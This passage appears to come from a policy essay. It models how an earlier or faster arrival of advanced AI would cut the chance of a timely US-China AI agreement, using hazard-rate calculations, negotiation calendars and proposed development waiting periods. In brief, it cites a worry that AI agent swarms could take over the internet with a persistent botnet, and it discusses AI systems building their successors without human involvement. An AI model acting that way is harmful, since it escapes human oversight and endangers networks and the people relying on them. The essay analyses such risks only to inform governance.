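The chance of still having no agreement halves every 48 months, so the chance of having one is 22.9 percent by month 18 and 29.3 percent by month 24. If advanced AI arrives in month 18 instead of month 24, the chance of having an agreement by then is 6.4 percentage points lower, or about one point for each month.

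A constant hazard rate is unrealistic at the start, because it allows governments to conclude a treaty in the first week. If an agreement needs at least 12 months, and the median is still 48, the formula after month 12 becomes

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t − 12)/36)

The chance is then 20.6 percent by month 24 and 10.9 percent by month 18. Losing the same six months now lowers the chance by 9.7 points, almost half of it.

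Both formulas make agreement most likely as soon as it becomes possible. Guest's range of two to eight years suggests instead that few agreements come very early and most cluster around the middle. The last column of the table uses a lognormal curve, a common choice for durations, with 5 percent of agreements concluded within two years, half within four and 95 percent within eight.

| Arrival of advanced AI moves | Loss with a constant hazard rate | Loss with a 12-month minimum | Loss with a curve fitted to Guest's range |
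|---|---|---|---|
| From month 12 to month 6 | 7.6 points | 0 | about 0 |
| From month 24 to month 18 | 6.4 points | 9.7 points | 4.0 points |
| From month 48 to month 42 | 4.5 points | 6.1 points | 12.4 points |
| From month 288 to month 282 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | about 0 |

If the panel's estimate of 2050 is right, AI arriving six months earlier would hardly matter under any of these assumptions, because governments would almost certainly have finished negotiating by then. Six months also matter little if AI arrives too soon for any agreement to be ready. The chance of finishing an agreement in time falls most when AI is due around the time the talks would probably end. On the fitted curve, the largest drop is about 13 percentage points, for an arrival in month 43.

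These percentages are too high in one respect, because in all three models every effort eventually succeeds. Multiplying by Guest's 42 percent chance of serious US-China talks reduces the 6.4-point loss to 2.7 points. A government that thinks talks are less likely would get a smaller loss.

The models also assign no value to an agreement that comes a week late. Most late agreements would keep some of their value, although SALT I, which did not limit multiple warheads, showed that governments find it harder to remove a technology than to prevent its deployment. An agreement to warn one another about accidents would lose little value by being late, but an agreement to prevent a particular training run would lose nearly all of it.

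### When AI comes earlier, and when it comes faster

In the probability models, talks start on a fixed date. If an AI incident starts them instead, an earlier arrival of advanced AI may not reduce the time available for an agreement. Suppose an incident in month 12 starts a process that takes 20 months, and the dangerous capability arrives in month 36. The agreement is then ready in month 32, four months before the capability arrives.

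| What changes | Shock | Agreement ready | Capability arrives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | month 12 | month 32 | month 36 | 4 months |
| AI comes six months earlier, and the shock starts the talks | month 6 | month 26 | month 30 | 4 months |
| AI comes six months earlier, but the talks have fixed dates | month 6 | month 32 | month 30 | −2 months |
| AI advances 1.5 times as fast, and the shock starts the talks | month 8 | month 28 | month 24 | −4 months |
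| AI advances 1.5 times as fast, but the talks have fixed dates | month 8 | month 32 | month 24 | −8 months |

When the shock starts the talks, the margin is

margin = G/k − D

where G is the original gap between the shock and the capability (24 months here), k is the factor by which AI speeds up, and D is the length of the talks (20 months). A shift leaves the gap alone, so it does not appear in the formula. A speed-up shrinks the gap, and the margin is gone once k reaches 24/20, or 1.2. Even a fairly small speed-up would therefore make this agreement late, however promptly governments reacted to the shock.

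Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up by more than that. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very unsure of that share.

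In the example, a speed-up of 1.3 turns the four-month margin into a shortfall of about 1.5 months. The shortfall grows to 8 months with a speed-up of 2 and 12 months with a speed-up of 3. To keep the four-month margin at twice the pace, governments would have to finish in 8 months instead of 20.

The METR finding has serious caveats. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Still, the result surprised well-informed people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

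All these examples assume that the pace of AI does not change how long talks take. Nobody has tested this assumption. Faster AI could make governments more or less willing to hold out for better terms, which could lengthen or shorten the talks. AI tools could also help officials compare drafts or design inspections. Verification equipment would still need serial time for the steps that engineers can only do one after another.

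### What happens to meetings with fixed dates

If diplomats meet once a year and advanced AI arrives six months earlier, they lose either one meeting or none, depending on whether one was due in those six months. The average loss is half a meeting.

In the talks on autonomous weapons, for example, the next decision is due in November 2028. If a new kind of weapon, such as drone swarms that plan their own attacks, arrived in February 2029, governments could decide on rules three months before it arrived. If it arrived in August 2028 instead, their decision would come three months after it.

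An arrival six months earlier would make a timely decision late only if the weapon had been due within six months after the meeting. A weapon due in June 2028 would come before the meeting anyway, and one due in September 2029 would still come after it, in March 2029.

When meetings are less frequent, an earlier arrival of advanced AI is less likely to eliminate a decision, but the loss is more serious. If decisions are made every two years, an arrival six months earlier has a one-in-four chance of eliminating one, and the next opportunity is two years later. With annual meetings, the chance is one in two and the wait is one year. The average wait is six months in both cases, but a single missed decision can do much more harm than that average suggests.

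Election dates are also fixed, and elections can affect the chance of an agreement more than any conference. The next American president will take office in January 2029. A new president can change stalled talks quickly, as the extension of New START in 2021 showed. If advanced AI arrived in September 2028 instead of March 2029, the next president would have no chance to do this before it arrived. But the next administration could be less willing to negotiate than the current one, in which case the earlier arrival would not reduce the chance of an agreement.

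### Which AI talks would start sooner

Most current AI diplomacy follows the calendar:

| Process | What sets its dates | What would happen if AI came six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | One host at a time, with Geneva next in 2027 | The dates would stay the same |
| UN Global Dialogue | A yearly session, with the second due in May 2027 | The dates would stay the same |
| Autonomous weapons talks | A mandate that ends in November 2028 | The dates would stay the same |
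| Council of Europe convention | Each party's own ratification procedure | Little would change unless an incident alarmed parliaments |
| US-China AI dialogue | Trade talks and leaders' meetings | Leaders could add a session, but would probably wait for a planned one |
| Setting up the US-China incident channel | A leaders' meeting, possibly after pressure from an incident | Some of the work could start sooner |
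| Using the US-China incident channel | AI incidents | Its use would start sooner, if it was open |
| Forethought's proposed treaty convention | An agreed AI threshold | It would start sooner, but no government has adopted the plan |
| Verification equipment | A decision to pay for it, then serial time | An incident could bring the decision forward but not shorten the work |

Six months could matter a lot for an agreement as modest as the incident channel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His essay appeared in September, so that means between March and September 2027. If officials set up the channel as quickly as the 1963 hotline, it would open in mid-February, one to seven months before such a swarm might become possible.

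If the capability came six months earlier and the channel's date did not change, the margin would be between minus five months and plus one month. A channel could help each government convince the other that it had not launched a botnet, though it could not stop one. Amodei's dates come from a personal worry rather than a measured trend, so the example illustrates the size of the effect more than its likelihood.

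### What an extra month would be worth

People also disagree politically about whether months matter, and they would use the time differently. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would use it mainly for public debate and for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. International coordination is the last of his three steps.

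He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Diplomats can waste time too, as the long talks on autonomous weapons show, so an extra month is valuable only if people can use it to do something they could not do before.

Amodei thinks politics is too slow for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning in September that "passing laws can take time". He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while governments prepare laws.

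More than a thousand people at AI companies have asked for something closer to diplomatic preparation. Their letter, Pacing the Frontier, has 1,224 signatories and requests American support for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now.

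The letter's approach makes early months valuable even when no government wants a treaty yet. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied would need years of research before they could be used. They also think that good verification could encourage governments to negotiate, as it has in the past. If so, a month of engineering now would shorten the wait later and raise the chance that talks begin. But the early months help only if someone is doing the work, and little of it was under way in early 2025.

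#### How many months a waiting period would buy

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

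Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

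These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He also modelled a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the large first stage of training a model, while other research continued. In his model, this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

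In the probability models above, delaying the arrival of advanced AI from month 24 to month 26 raises the chance of an agreement by two percentage points with a constant hazard rate and by three with a 12-month minimum. A two-week delay adds less than one point. So even the stricter waiting period, which Amodei proposed for a different purpose, would not by itself make a treaty much more likely.

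Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He considers a case in which six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower still, presumably because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

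Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. He thinks the first few months matter mainly because they might lead to an agreement that allows years of slowdown.

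#### If the obstacle is political will

Others doubt that governments would use the time. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, and he told a panel that the competition complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An extra six months would not weaken that belief, and might strengthen it if China used them to narrow the gap.

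Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also sees the terms as the obstacle. He argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If he is right, changing what the United States offers or threatens could achieve more than another year of meetings on the present terms would.

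In the probability model, a lack of political will means a hazard rate near zero. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously before advanced AI arrived, the loss from its arriving six months earlier would fall from 6.4 points to about 0.6. The value of a month would then depend mostly on how likely leaders are to change their minds, and on whether gaining or losing a month affects that likelihood.

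#### If capability itself brings governments to the table

AI might change leaders' minds. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, written shortly after Amodei's first essay, Hanania described growing momentum for regulation in the United States. It began with the Hugging Face attack, continued when an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety and appeared on television, and increased when the heads of rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay. He thought it would be surprising if no slowdown followed.

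Suppose that serious talks cannot begin until such a shock, and that the hazard rate is constant afterwards with the same 48-month median. If the capability comes 24 months after the shock, the chance of an agreement by then is 29.3 percent. Moving both dates six months earlier does not change this. Doubling the pace of AI cuts the gap to 12 months and the chance to 15.9 percent. People who expect capability to prompt diplomacy should therefore worry less about AI arriving early than about a short gap between the first alarming systems and the dangerous ones.

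The events of 2026 support this view better for companies than for governments. Amodei says that faster progress and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind, and his company has since adopted a short waiting period. Washington and Beijing both rejected his call, after which Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* contrasted a fearful industry with fearless governments. The two governments did agree to talk and to warn each other about incidents, so shocks may prompt modest agreements while a lack of political will remains the main obstacle to strict ones.

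#### Time without an agreement

The United States might also gain time on its own. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and research. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. If American companies delayed new models by six months, for example, Chinese developers would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without a deal and probably keep its lead.

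How a delay would help diplomacy depends on what is delayed. Holding back public releases does not stop a company from developing new capabilities internally, so it would not postpone the dangers that arise inside the company. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow that development, but ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead.

If such limits postponed advanced AI from month 24 to month 30, the chance of an agreement in the constant-hazard model would rise from 29.3 to 35.2 percent. That assumes both governments would negotiate as seriously as before. China might feel less pressure to make a deal once the United States had slowed down. It might also take the American restraint as the sign of good faith that Lifland hopes for, which could raise the chance of an agreement more than the extra six months would.
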